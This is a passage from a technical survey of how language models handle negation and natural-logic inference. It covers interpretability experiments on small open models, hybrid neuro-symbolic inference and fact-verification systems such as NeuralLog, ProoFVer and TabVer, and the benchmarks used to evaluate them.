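Because the training selects directions that produce the right answer, it might find ones that simply copy the source's answer. The team guarded against this with special cases. For example, the source may differ from the base in the polarity of both the claim and the assumption, so that both have the same answer, but inserting only the source's claim polarity should reverse the base's answer. The table gives the percentage of swaps with the predicted effect, at the last token of the claim and at the point where the model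 is about to answer. Each score is the lowest across the relevant special cases, on events not used in training.

| Variable | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, answer | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim's polarity | 88.1% | 13.3% | 77.0% | 52.4% |
| Assumption's polarity | 70.2% | 15.3% | 68.3% | 41.7% |
| Matching | 90.7% | 62.9% | 88.4% | 68.9% |
| Relative polarity | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

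The computation appears to happen in stages. The separate polarities are clearest at the end of the claim and much weaker by the answer, where only the result of comparing them matters. In Qwen3-8B, the best layer is 14 for the claim's polarity, 16 for matching and 18 for relative polarity. Scrambling these subspaces hurt accuracy far more than scrambling random subspaces of the same size.

Despite the scores above 99%, the swaps can't distinguish a representation of relative polarity from a decision between "true" and "false", as Doan and colleagues acknowledge. When an assumption matches the claim, the answer is always "true" if their polarities agree and "false" if they disagree.

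Another experiment tested whether matching and relative polarity work together. It started with a prompt in which no assumption matched, so the answer was "unknown". The researchers then inserted the matching subspace from one source and the relative polarity subspace from another. In Qwen3-8B, inserting both produced the predicted true or false answer in 92% to 98% of cases, while inserting only one did so in at most 3%. In Phi-4 Mini, inserting both worked in 63% to 92% of cases, and inserting only one worked in at most 12.5%.

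### Where the relation code fails

If the subspace for relative polarity holds a general code for agreement and disagreement, its contents should mean the same thing whichever prompt they come from. The team tested this by taking the contents from source prompts with and without a matching assumption and inserting them into prompts that had one.

| Source | Its relative polarity | Predicted effect | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 Mini |
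|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a match | same as base | answer stays | 98% | 86% |
| Has a match | opposite | answer reverses | over 99% | over 99% |
| Has no match | same as base | answer stays | 0.1–11% | 2–14% |
| Has no match | opposite | answer reverses | over 99% | over 99% |

When the source had no match, the answer reversed almost every time, whatever the intended relative polarity. The third row therefore shows that the vector didn't encode the relation, although the last row alone would have looked like a success.

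The training data may explain why. Whenever a source in these data had no match, its relative polarity was the opposite of the base's, and the correct response was to reverse the answer. The search could therefore succeed by finding directions that reverse the answer whenever the source has no match. Different training data might lead to a better subspace. The model may also have no such code in these prompts, because it can answer "unknown" without comparing polarities. The same doubt applies to the experiment that combined two subspaces, since its source for relative polarity had no match either. That experiment shows that the two subspaces interact, but not that the model multiplies one variable by the other.

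Other tests showed the result isn't tied to a single phrase. The team learned the subspaces only from sentences with *did not*, but the relative polarity subspace worked just as well with *never*, *failed to* and *it is not the case that*. They also tried 155 groups of MNLI examples in which negating the premise, the hypothesis or both gives the expected labels. Swaps made at the answer, using a source with the opposite relative polarity, reversed the model's preference between true and false in 91% of cases in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Phi-4 Mini. Changing "unknown" to a definite answer worked only about 65% of the time. Deciding whether two sentences describe the same event is much harder when they don't match word for word.

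Doan and colleagues say that they have not established "a complete natural-logic implementation". Their hypothesis checks only whether names and verbs are identical, so it doesn't cover the fact that visiting Paris entails visiting a city. It also doesn't cover the way a sentence changes the relations between its parts. Given "No one visited PlaceA", it would answer "unknown" to "John visited PlaceA" because *no one* and *John* are different subjects, but the correct answer is "false". The study supports the narrower claim that two small language models, with no special training, seem to work out whether two sentences are about the same event and combine that with the sentences' polarity.

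### Finding what "not" applies to

In sentences as short as "John did not visit PlaceA", *not* applies to the whole event. In longer ones, a model has to work out how much of the sentence the negation covers, which linguists call its scope. In natural logic, the scope determines which entailment relations are reversed.

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested this with sentences from online reviews, such as "I do not call customer service often". They gave the models ten solved examples and no instructions. One task was to find the negation word, and the other was to mark its scope in one of several formats.

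| Task | GPT-J-6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Find the negation word | 62.0% | 64.3% |
| Copy out the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% |
| Put the scope in brackets | 22.6% | 69.8% |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5% | 32.6% |
| Label each token 0 or 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A model that has identified the scope should be able to report it in any of these formats, but Qwen3-4B's score fell by more than half when it had to give only the last word. The zeros in the final row are probably due more to the difficulty of producing a list of the right length than to negation. Simple baselines got about 56% on scope and 65% on the negation word, so neither model did better than a baseline at finding the negation word.

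The researchers then looked for function vectors. These are built from the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. The researchers averaged the outputs of certain heads over many prompts with solved examples of the same task, then added the result to the model's internal vectors on a prompt with no examples. If the model then performs the task, the vector carries a usable representation of that task. They also tried a related method that replaces the internal vector instead of adding to it.

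These vectors worked for finding the negation word in up to 90% of cases in GPT-J-6B and 80% in Qwen3-4B, counting only questions the model could answer when given examples. For scope, they worked in at most about half. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that tasks with longer answers may be harder to capture in a vector. Answer length can't be the whole explanation, because the vectors also did poorly when the answer was only the last word. The models may do part of the scope task without a single, reusable representation of it.

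### How a model chooses an answer after "not"

Judging a claim is easier in one respect than completing a sentence, because the claim already contains all the words. To complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model has to produce a word for something that isn't an amphibian. It could suppress the words for amphibians or build a representation of *not an amphibian* that favours words like *mammal*.

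Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found that models do both. They wrote 162 questions in four wordings each and tested six open models on them with and without the negation. The models preferred the correct answer in 92% to 97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Adding the negation shifted their preference towards the correct answer at least 95% of the time, but often by too little to change the answer.

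The researchers traced part of the problem to attention in the later layers, which favours words associated with the negated concept. When they stopped these layers from bringing in information from other tokens, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. These are the best results across all choices of starting layer, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. In OLMo 2, whose developers published versions from different stages of training, accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early in pretraining before partly recovering. The model seems to learn which words go together before it learns to override those associations.

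Zhou and colleagues studied the internal steps in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. By the fourth layer of Llama, information about *not* has reached the word it negates. Around layer 14, attention moves a combined representation to the end of the prompt, and blocking attention there makes accuracy drop sharply. To interpret this representation, they converted the attention outputs into scores for words, which favoured *solid* after "not gas" and *America* after "not in Asia".

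For over 80% of the prompts, another language model judged that the ten most favoured words in at least one of nine layers included something related to the negated phrase. Words for the original concept were among the most suppressed for over 30%. One relevant word in 90 is enough to count, which is a loose standard, but it applies to both figures, so the comparison still suggests that constructing the negated meaning matters more than suppressing the original concept.

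*Solid* entails *not gas* but doesn't mean the same thing, just as with *fish* and *nonhuman*. A model can finish the sentence well by favouring *solid*, but this doesn't show that it represents everything that isn't a gas.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found a cruder process with negated questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They gave eight models questions from six benchmarks and kept the ones that each model answered correctly without the negation. With the negation, the models repeated the original answer, here "Madrid", in 37% to 71% of cases, and more often when they had been more confident of it.

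Questions like this are rare in ordinary conversation, and a model that treated the *not* as a typing mistake would also answer "Madrid". The internal evidence supports a different explanation, at least in the open models the team examined. When a model succeeds, attention heads that retrieve the original answer become weaker, while others strengthen the general category, such as cities. Certain neurons then promote a default member of the category, such as Paris. This default tends to be the same whatever the original answer was, so the model often fails when the default is the answer it should avoid. In failures, the same changes occur but are weaker. In one attention head of Gemma 3 12B, attention to the words that identify the answer fell from 36% to 9% in successful cases, and from 38% to 17% in failures.

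Yoon and colleagues used this diagnosis to design a training method that requires a larger shift when the model is more confident of the original answer. In Gemma 3 12B, it raised the share of changed answers from 58% to 97% on the benchmark used for training and from 47% to 85% on the other five benchmarks. Ordinary fine-tuning changed about as many answers, but the model kept giving the same few replacements. A model's score on negated questions can therefore rise substantially without the model learning to work out what the negation excludes.

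### What small open models can and can't show

The experiments on internal states all used models with at most about 12 billion parameters. Researchers need a model's weights to swap its vectors, and companies don't publish the weights of their strongest models. Yoon and colleagues also tested two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, but only on their answers. Neither was its company's strongest model by the end of 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated the original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%, so the behaviour isn't confined to small models, but it's unknown whether the cause is the same.

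Model size seems to affect behaviour. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 39% with 4 billion parameters to 47% with 12 billion and 63% with 27 billion. But models of the same size can differ greatly. Llama 3.1 8B answered "true" to nearly everything in Doan and colleagues' task, while Qwen3-8B made almost no mistakes. The staged computation found in Qwen3-8B may therefore not exist even in other models of its size, let alone in much larger ones.

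These experiments also studied models that answer directly. A stronger model can write out its reasoning first, so it doesn't have to keep every intermediate relation in its internal vectors. For example, it can write down that two sentences describe the same event, read that back, and then compare their polarities. Finding the steps of such a computation would require intervening on the written text as well as on the vectors.

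## How can natural logic and learned representations be combined in one system?

We don't need to find natural logic inside a network to use the two together. We can write its rules into an ordinary program and use networks for what the rules leave open. A hybrid system of this kind has five jobs:

1. Find edits that turn the premise into the hypothesis.
2. Judge the relation between the old and new words in each edit.
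3. Work out how the rest of the sentence changes that relation.
4. Join the relations in order.
5. Choose among the possible sequences of edits.

Neural networks suit the first two jobs, which depend on more facts about words and paraphrases than anyone can list. The third is harder to assign, because the projectivity signatures are known but applying them requires a correct parse of the sentence. The fourth, joining the relations, needs only a small table. NatLog used learning for little more than the second job. Later systems used networks for more of the work, until language models did everything except the joining.

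### One pair, step by step

In an example from *NeuralLog* (Chen, Gao and Moss, 2021), the premise describes a motorcyclist with a red helmet riding a blue motorcycle down the road, and the hypothesis is "A motorcyclist is riding a motorbike along a roadway."

NeuralLog first parses the premise and marks the polarity of each word. It then aligns the two sentences to find what differs, and makes these edits:

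| Edit | Basis | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| delete *with a red helmet* | monotonicity rule | forward entailment |
| delete *blue* | monotonicity rule | forward entailment |
| replace *motorcycle* with *motorbike* | list of synonyms | equivalence |
| replace *down the road* with *along a roadway* | paraphrase network | equivalence |

Every step is an equivalence or a forward entailment, so the premise entails the hypothesis. If both sentences began with *no*, the first two deletions would be invalid, and the polarity marks would rule them out.

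For the last edit, NeuralLog splits both sentences into phrases and passes each pair of phrases to a version of ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT, that was fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases. If ALBERT gives a pair a probability above 0.85 of being paraphrases, NeuralLog treats the two phrases as equivalent.

Many other edits are possible at each step, so NeuralLog keeps the edited sentences whose vectors are closest to the hypothesis's vector and continues from those. This use of similarity is sensible because it only affects which sentences the program edits next. Similarity alone would also favour replacing *turtle* with *crocodile*, but the monotonicity rules never produce that edit.

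The paraphrase network is less safe. One paraphrase that Chen and colleagues list pairs "holding fishing poles" with "holding tools used for fishing". A fishing pole is a tool used for fishing, but so is a net, so the relation is forward entailment. Treating it as equivalence does no harm in their example, but under *nobody* it would let the system infer from "nobody is holding a pole" that nobody is holding a net.

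### Rules before the network, or alongside it

The first major successor to NatLog was *NaturalLI* (Angeli and Manning, 2014). Manning also worked on the 2014 proposal. NaturalLI judges common-sense statements, such as "cats have tails", by searching for a sequence of edits that connects the statement to a known fact in a very large database. Angeli's doctoral thesis (2016) calls the method a "probabilistic relaxation of natural logic". Each edit carries a penalty, which is larger for doubtful edits. Going from "cats purr" to "kittens purr" is valid and carries a small penalty. Replacing *cats* with *dogs* because their vectors are similar is a guess, so it should lower the program's confidence in the result.

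*MonaLog* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses only strict edits. It generates every sentence it can reach from the premise in at most two replacements, along with sentences that contradict these, and looks for the hypothesis among them. If it doesn't find the hypothesis, it answers "neutral". Its word relations come from WordNet and a short handwritten list that includes the chain *every* ≤ *most* ≤ *many* ≤ *some*.

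That answer only means that MonaLog found no proof. On a partly corrected version of SICK, it was right about 98.5% of the pairs it labelled as entailments, but it found only about half of all entailments. It missed many of the rest because the hypothesis had a different grammatical structure from the premise.

Hu and colleagues therefore kept MonaLog's entailments and contradictions and gave BERT every pair that MonaLog labeled neutral. This raised accuracy over BERT alone from 85.0% to 86.0% on the corrected data, but lowered it from 86.7% to 85.4% on the original data. Only 80% of MonaLog's contradictions are correct under the original labels, so keeping them all replaces some of BERT's correct answers. The one-point gain is weak evidence for the combination because the team made the final corrections itself and tuned MonaLog to them.

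The rules worked better for generating training data. MonaLog produced about 40,000 entailments and contradictions from the SICK training sentences. The researchers checked 100 of these and found no wrong labels, though ten of the sentences were unnatural, such as one about a plane "in a very blue sky in a blue sky". Adding the new pairs to BERT's training data raised its accuracy on the corrected data to 86.5%. The combined system reached 87.5% when the researchers also relabelled BERT's uncertain answers as neutral.

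In NeuralLog, the two halves can contribute to the same proof. These are the scores on the original SICK:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MonaLog | 77.2% |
| Beltagy and colleagues | 85.1% |
| MonaLog, then BERT | 85.4% |
| BERT | 86.7% |
| NeuralLog | 90.3% |
| NeuralLog without the paraphrase network | 71.4% |
| NeuralLog without the monotonicity rules | 74.7% |

The two halves together beat BERT by 3.6 points, though neither comes close to it on its own. This is probably because a single proof often needs both a deletion and a paraphrase, as in the motorcycle example, so it fails if either half is removed.

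On MED, a test of monotonicity inference, NeuralLog scored 93.4%. BERT scored 44.7% after training on MNLI and 71.6% after extra training on monotonicity. The gap is largest in downward contexts, where BERT trained only on MNLI scored 22.8%. That low score agrees with Geiger and colleagues' finding that BERT failed to account for *not*. NeuralLog's high score is less informative, because MED tests exactly what NeuralLog's rules encode.

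### Rules inside the network

When NeuralLog gives a wrong answer, nothing automatically adjusts its paraphrase network. Network training needs a differentiable system, in which small changes to any internal number produce small, calculable changes in the output. Choosing one of seven relations is not differentiable, but assigning each a probability is. If P and Q give the probabilities for two successive edits, then the probability that their join is T is:

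P⋈Q(T) = the sum of P(R) × Q(S) over all R and S for which R ⋈ S = T

Suppose the first edit yields alternation with probability 0.9 and independence with probability 0.1, and the second yields negation with probability 0.8 and independence with probability 0.2. Alternation joined with negation gives forward entailment, with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The remaining 0.28 goes to independence if we count indefinite joins as independence, as NatLog did.

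In *Exploring End-to-end Differentiable Natural Logic Modeling* (2020), Yufei Feng and colleagues build the operations of natural logic out of trainable network modules. The system can learn word relations from ordinary NLI labels, without labels for individual edits. But several sequences of relations lead to the same label, so training can reward the wrong sequence. Their 2022 follow-up chooses definite relations instead. During training, it revises relations that lead to a wrong label and uses outside knowledge to discourage sequences that reach the right label by accident.

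*Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (Zhang and Alanwar, 2026) builds a different kind of monotone inference into language models. Its example is "most of most students passed", which models tend to interpret as "most". The layer makes the model estimate a proportion between 0 and 1, and gives each of eight quantifiers a point on that scale. After training, *most* is at about 0.78. For "most of most", the layer multiplies 0.78 by 0.78 to get about 0.61, and picks the quantifier whose point is nearest.

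Zhang and Alanwar proved that a larger proportion can never lead to a smaller quantifier. But on 900 nested phrases, the layer chose the right quantifier only 31% of the time in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning got 16%, or 25% with a similar multiplication step added afterwards.

This is monotonicity in a quantity, which differs from the monotonicity of natural logic. The layer puts *none* below *some* and *some* below *all*. *All* entails *some*, at least when the set being described isn't empty, but *some* excludes *none*. A single scale can't represent both relations, and it doesn't determine how *no* affects the entailment from *turtle* to *reptile*.

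### From a list of relations to a verdict

Most of the later hybrids check facts by comparing a claim with evidence, usually from Wikipedia. They decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient to do either. These verdicts correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral.

In *ProoFVer*, Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos (2021) trained a network to write the whole proof. Each step has three parts: a phrase from the claim, a phrase from the evidence, and the relation of the evidence phrase to the claim phrase. The network must copy the claim in order, take evidence phrases only from the evidence, and choose each relation from a fixed list. It therefore can't invent evidence, but it can still choose the wrong phrase or relation.

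A small automaton then reads the relations. It starts at "supported" and moves between the three verdicts:

| Current verdict | equivalence | forward | reverse | negation | alternation | independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| supported | supported | supported | not enough | refuted | refuted | not enough |
| refuted | refuted | not enough | refuted | supported | not enough | not enough |
| not enough | not enough | not enough | not enough | not enough | not enough | not enough |

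This is a compressed version of the join table. Equivalence and forward entailment both count as "supported", and negation and alternation both count as "refuted". For every join, the full table leads to the same verdict if indefinite joins count as "not enough". The fact-checking systems replace cover with independence because cover is so rare.

Aly, Strong and Vlachos (2023), in *QA-NatVer*, use the same kind of proof. In one of their examples, the claim is that Anne Rice was born in New Jersey:

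| Claim | Evidence | Relation | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne Rice | Anne Rice | equivalence | supported |
| was born | Born | equivalence | supported |
| in New Jersey | in New Orleans | alternation | refuted |

ProoFVer needed many proofs to learn from, but its main dataset, FEVER, had about 145,000 training claims and no proofs. Krishna and colleagues generated the proofs with WordNet, Wikidata and a database of paraphrases. They discarded any sequence of relations that didn't lead to the known verdict, and then used records of how annotators had altered Wikipedia sentences to write the claims. Accuracy on the development set was 80% with those records and 58% without them.

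On the FEVER test set, ProoFVer scored 79.5% and a conventional classifier with the same evidence retriever scored 79.2%, so writing a proof did not reduce accuracy. On altered claims designed to expose shortcuts, ProoFVer scored 82% and the next best model scored 68%, but the difference almost disappeared after both were trained on similar examples.

ProoFVer wrongly concluded that the evidence supported the claim that *Psych*, a comedy-drama, "is neither a drama nor comedy". It treated *neither* and *nor* as two separate negations, which cancelled out. Krishna and colleagues count this among the known limits of natural logic, but I think the error came more from the choice of phrases. "Neither a drama nor comedy" is a single negation of "a drama or a comedy". If the proof had treated the whole phrase as one edit, the automaton would have returned "refuted".

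QA-NatVer can merge up to four neighbouring phrases in a claim. For example, "was incapable" and "of writing" have no clear relation to the evidence separately, but together they are the negation of "she also wrote four books". A claim with five phrases can be divided in 15 ways, each giving a different proof. QA-NatVer finds the relation between phrases by prompting a language model with yes-or-no questions, such as whether one phrase is a paraphrase of the other. Trained on 32 claims, it scored 64% on FEVER, or 70% with a stronger language model. ProoFVer scored 36% with the same 32 claims, which is close to guessing.

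*Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (Strong, Aly and Vlachos, 2024) uses no training proofs. Its system, Zero-NatVer, prompts Llama 3 8B to divide the claim, match each part with evidence and answer ten differently worded questions about each relation. It averaged 59.9% on four English datasets, about nine points more than QA-NatVer scored with the same language model and no training.

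Arithmetic was still missing. If a table lists the populations of four municipalities, no single cell supports the claim that their total is "larger than 12,000". Aly and Vlachos (2024), in *TabVer*, have a language model ask for the total, extract the four numbers and add them up:

3,945 + 1,126 + 1,363 + 5,804 = 12,238

The proof then compares "larger than 12,000" with the sum, and the relation is forward entailment. Numbers also interact with monotonicity. "Two goals" and "five goals" usually exclude each other. But "everybody who scored two goals received a bonus" entails "everybody who scored five goals received a bonus", because "two" in that sentence means "at least two".

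After training on 64 claims, TabVer scored 71.4% on the table-based part of the FEVEROUS dataset. A classifier built on a language model that TabVer also uses scored 68.0%, and always answering "refuted" would score 61.7%. Programs that translate claims into database-style queries did worse, partly because Wikipedia tables are irregular. One of them found a usable query for only 41% of the claims, while TabVer always produced a proof. TabVer is also stricter about numbers. When Aly and Vlachos added 1 to a number in claims that the systems had correctly marked as supported, TabVer still accepted 36% of the altered claims, while the classifier accepted 63%.

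### Does the proof decide the answer?

The systems divide the work as follows:

| System | Finds the edits | Judges the relations | Allows for context | Gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonaLog with BERT | rules | word lists | rules | rules, or BERT if they find nothing |
| NeuralLog | rules, guided by vectors | word lists and a network | rules | rules |
| ProoFVer | network | network | network | automaton |
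| QA-NatVer | networks | language model | language model | automaton |
| Zero-NatVer | language model | language model | language model | automaton |
| TabVer | language models | language model | language model | automaton |

Krishna and colleagues call ProoFVer's proofs faithful by construction because the verdict depends only on the relations in the proof. The automaton does use only those relations, but the network that generates them takes the whole claim and all the evidence as input. It could in effect compute a verdict first and then generate relations that lead to it.

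There is some evidence that a system can predict verdicts accurately while getting many of the relations in its proofs wrong. Aly and colleagues asked people to check the relations in proofs for 20 claims on which ProoFVer and QA-NatVer had reached the same verdict. The participants judged 87.8% of QA-NatVer's relations correct, but only 63.4% of ProoFVer's, even though the fully trained ProoFVer is more accurate on FEVER. ProoFVer sometimes failed to mark a word, such as *Highway*, as equivalent to itself. Aly and colleagues suspect that it learned shortcuts from its automatically generated proofs. That seems plausible, since Krishna and colleagues had selected those proofs partly because they gave the right verdict.

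QA-NatVer's questions show the language model only two phrases at a time, but the model also judges the claim as a whole, and that judgment helps QA-NatVer select a proof. Without it, accuracy falls from 64.0% to 60.3%. Similarly, when Zero-NatVer matches a phrase with evidence, the language model also writes whether the evidence supports or refutes that phrase, which limits the relations the system considers next. Removing these hints lowers performance by 6.8 points on average.

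One of Zero-NatVer's examples is the claim that *Oliver Twist* was published before *The Pickwick Papers*. The language model compares the dates, 1837 and 1836, and marks the phrase "was published before" as refuted. The proof shows which phrase led to the verdict, but the reasoning about dates happens inside the network.

Even so, the proofs help readers. People who saw ProoFVer's proofs predicted its verdict correctly 82% of the time, compared with 69% for people who saw only the evidence. A reader who disagrees with a verdict can also point to the relation that caused it.

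### How errors add up

A proof is fully correct only if every relation in it is correct. If each is right with probability p, and errors are independent, a proof with n edits is fully right with probability pⁿ. At 95% accuracy per edit, a five-edit proof is fully right 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. The last two rows use the accuracies that people measured for the two systems:

| Accuracy per edit | 3 edits | 5 edits | 10 edits |
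|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 87.8% (QA-NatVer) | 68% | 52% | 27% |
| 63.4% (ProoFVer) | 25% | 10% | 1% |

Real errors are probably not independent, because one bad alignment can make several relations in the same proof wrong. The errors are then concentrated in fewer proofs, and more proofs are fully correct than the table suggests.

ProoFVer's verdict accuracy overstates the quality of its proofs. The proofs that people checked had just under three relations each. At that length, we would expect only about a quarter of ProoFVer's proofs to be fully right, yet its verdicts are right almost 80% of the time. Shortcuts may explain part of the difference. Many wrong relations also leave the verdict unchanged. For example, if the verdict so far is "supported", confusing equivalence with forward entailment doesn't change it.

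Searching for proofs creates the opposite problem. If a system tries hundreds of edit sequences and accepts the first one that works, a single bad edit in any sequence can make it report an entailment that doesn't hold. MonaLog's limit of two replacements reduces this risk but also makes it miss longer proofs.

### Translating into formal logic

Beltagy and colleagues chose first-order logic over natural logic because it can represent how far a negation reaches and keep track of people and things across several paragraphs. It can also combine any number of premises, which the edit method can't. To supply facts about words, they turned distributional similarity into weighted rules:

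∀x (grumpy(x) → sad(x)), with a weight based on the similarity of *grumpy* and *sad*

They found that an asymmetric measure gives better weights than cosine similarity, as we would expect for a rule with a direction. A Markov logic network then assigns a probability to each possible world w:

P(w) = exp(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …) / Z

Here wᵢ is the weight of rule i, nᵢ is the number of cases in which the rule holds in that world, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If "ogres are grumpy" has a weight of 1.5, a world with one cheerful ogre is e¹·⁵ ≈ 4.5 times less probable than an otherwise identical world in which that ogre is grumpy. Doubt about a word therefore affects how probable the conclusion is, while an ordinary logical proof either uses a rule or doesn't.

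This approach requires a full translation of every sentence. Beltagy and colleagues used several parses of each sentence to reduce the effect of parsing errors. They had to add assumptions about which expressions refer to the same thing, a problem SNLI's designers also faced.

Large language models have made translation much easier. Putra, Basuki and colleagues (2026), in *NL2Logic*, use one to break a sentence into smaller and smaller clauses, and an ordinary program to assemble the results into code for Z3, a widely used automatic solver. For instance, "All people who regularly drink coffee are dependent on caffeine" becomes:

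∀x (Drink(x) → Dependent(x))

About 99% of the output is valid code. Across twelve models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, the method improved accuracy on inference problems by an average of 30% over the best earlier method.

Valid code can still have the wrong meaning. In another of the paper's examples, Rina is either a student who is unaware that caffeine is a drug or a non-student who is aware of it, but the formula printed beside the sentence makes her either a student who is aware or a non-student who is unaware. A solver would reason correctly from that formula and reach wrong conclusions about Rina. A proof assistant, which checks every step of a formal proof, has the same limit because it can guarantee that the deduction is valid but not that the text was translated correctly into its language.

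Word meanings are also a problem because the solver treats *Drink* only as a symbol. If another sentence says that Rina has an espresso every morning, the solver can't use the rule about coffee unless someone adds that espresso is coffee. Natural logic needs the same fact, but its method includes a regular step for finding such facts. In a translation, the language model has to detect that the two sentences should share a symbol or that a rule is missing.

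### Letting a language model answer directly

The simplest alternative is to give a language model the claim and the evidence and ask for the verdict. Strong and colleagues compared this with Zero-NatVer, using Llama 3 8B for both:

| Dataset | With a proof | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Climate-FEVER | 51.1% | 58.6% |
| PubHealth | 70.0% | 78.2% |
| SciFact | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Hover | 60.3% | 57.0% |
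| Average | 59.9% | 62.7% |

The direct answers were better on average, mainly because of the climate and health datasets. Strong and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen some of the test data during pretraining, which would favour the direct method. The proof method is also at a disadvantage because a single phrase labelled "independence" keeps the automaton in "not enough information" permanently, however clear the rest of the evidence is. A model that answers directly can ignore that phrase if it doesn't matter.

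TabVer, by contrast, beat a direct classifier by 3.4 points. However, its training claims came with handwritten proofs and arithmetic, while the classifier's came only with verdicts. Both comparisons also used small models that gave a verdict without written reasoning. A stronger model that writes out its reasoning would be much harder to beat, but it would also improve the hybrid. On SciFact, Zero-NatVer's accuracy rose from 42% with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to 60% with the 70-billion-parameter one.

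Plain-text reasoning has the widest coverage of these methods. It can handle dates, ellipsis, several premises and irrelevant phrases without a special rule for each. However, Aly and Vlachos point out that an explanation a model writes alongside its answer doesn't necessarily reflect how it reached that answer. A reader can still judge whether the written argument is good, but has to check each step, including those an automaton or a solver would carry out without error.

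## Which tasks would show that a combination works?

A hybrid system can reach the right verdict through wrong relations, as ProoFVer often did. A high score on an ordinary NLI or fact-checking test therefore isn't enough to show that a system combines natural logic with learned vectors. We can instead test the parts of natural logic's reasoning separately:

| Requirement | Task |
|---|---|
| The system gives the right relation between two words | Label word pairs with all seven relations |
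| Its relations agree with one another under joins | Ask about x and y, y and z, and x and z, and compare the answers |
| It works out how a context changes a relation | Put the same word pair under *some*, *no*, *every* and *not* |
| It generalises to new words and deeper sentences | Leave some words, and all sentences above a certain depth, out of training |
| It uses the relations to reach its answer | Change one relation inside the system and check that the answer changes as the join table predicts |

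A system can meet one of these requirements and fail another. In the MoNLI experiment, for instance, BERT's answers reflected which of two nouns was more general but didn't account for the word *not*.

We can't tell from a system's answers alone whether it uses the relations. If a model's weights are public, researchers can test this with interchange interventions. In a hybrid, they can overwrite the output of the component that judges relations between words. Suppose this component returns alternation for *New Jersey* and *New Orleans*, and the verdict is "refuted". If researchers change alternation to equivalence and everything else in the claim matches, the verdict should become "supported". If it stays "refuted", the system reached its verdict some other way.

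### Testing all seven relations

In 2014, Bowman and colleagues knew of no resource that labelled an ordinary vocabulary with the seven relations, so their WordNet experiment used only three. The usual NLI labels don't distinguish all seven either, because they merge them into three groups.

Cover is the least tested of the seven relations. A system that always mistakes it for independence will lose hardly any marks, because NLI tests label both as neutral. The mistake matters only when the system joins cover with another relation. For example, suppose one edit changes "Stimpy is a cat" to "Stimpy is a dog", and a single further edit changes that to "Stimpy is not a poodle". The first edit is alternation, and the second is cover, because everything is either a dog or not a poodle, and many dogs are both. Joining the two correctly gives forward entailment from the first sentence to the last.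 A system that replaces cover with independence, as the fact-checking hybrids do, misses this entailment.

Four yes-or-no questions would distinguish all seven relations, one for each of the four regions into which two sets divide the universe:

| Relation of x to y | Can something be both? | x but not y? | y but not x? | Neither? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equivalence (*couch*, *sofa*) | yes | no | no | yes |
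| forward entailment (*crow*, *bird*) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| reverse entailment (*bird*, *crow*) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| negation (*human*, *nonhuman*) | no | yes | yes | no |
| alternation (*cat*, *dog*) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| cover (*animal*, *nonhuman*) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| independence (*turtle*, *pet*) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Such a test needs the same number of pairs for each relation, because nearly all pairs chosen at random are independent. Geiger and colleagues balanced the relations between phrases in their artificial sentences, but 98% of the resulting sentence pairs were still neutral, so they had to balance the labels as well.

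### What existing tests measure

FraCaS covers the widest range of logical constructions of the tests here. Its problems include quantifiers, comparatives, ellipsis, time and belief, and some have as many as five premises. But it has only 346 problems, or about 38 per section. A system that would get 90% right in the long run could easily score anywhere from 80% to 100% on a section of that size. AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) also criticize its size in a survey of diagnostic tests. They found that these tests share no standard list of linguistic phenomena, so "negation" scores from two tests may measure different things.

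A combined system should also attempt the problems with several premises, which NatLog skipped.

HELP and MED, both from 2019, focus on monotonicity. HELP has about 36,000 automatically generated sentence pairs for training. MED has 5,382 pairs for testing, some written by crowd workers and some taken from linguistics papers. Their two labels are entailment and non-entailment, so they can't show whether a system recognises exclusion. For a hybrid like NeuralLog, which has the monotonicity rules built in, MED mostly tests the parser and the word lists.

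In 2020, Kyle Richardson, Hai Hu and colleagues built eight artificial datasets called semantic fragments. Each has its own small grammar and focuses on one kind of reasoning, such as negation, quantifiers, counting, conditionals or monotonicity. BERT did poorly on them after training on ordinary NLI data, but it mastered all eight after a few more minutes of fine-tuning. That is encouraging, but a model can learn the patterns of a small grammar without being able to apply the same logic to other sentences.

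Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2020) tested new combinations directly in *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?*. For example, the training data might show, in sentences with *some*, that *small dog* entails *dog* and *dog* entails *animal*. It might also show that "no animals run" entails "no dogs run". The model is then tested on whether "no dogs run" entails "no small dogs run", which combines pieces that appear in the training data but never together.

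Three neural models handled new combinations well when the test sentences had nearly the same structure as the training sentences. Their performance dropped significantly when the structure changed slightly, even though the training data contained every word and phrase in the test. *Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference* (2022) used one of these training-test splits, with 3,270 training and about 9,112 test examples. BERT again had high training accuracy but limited test accuracy.

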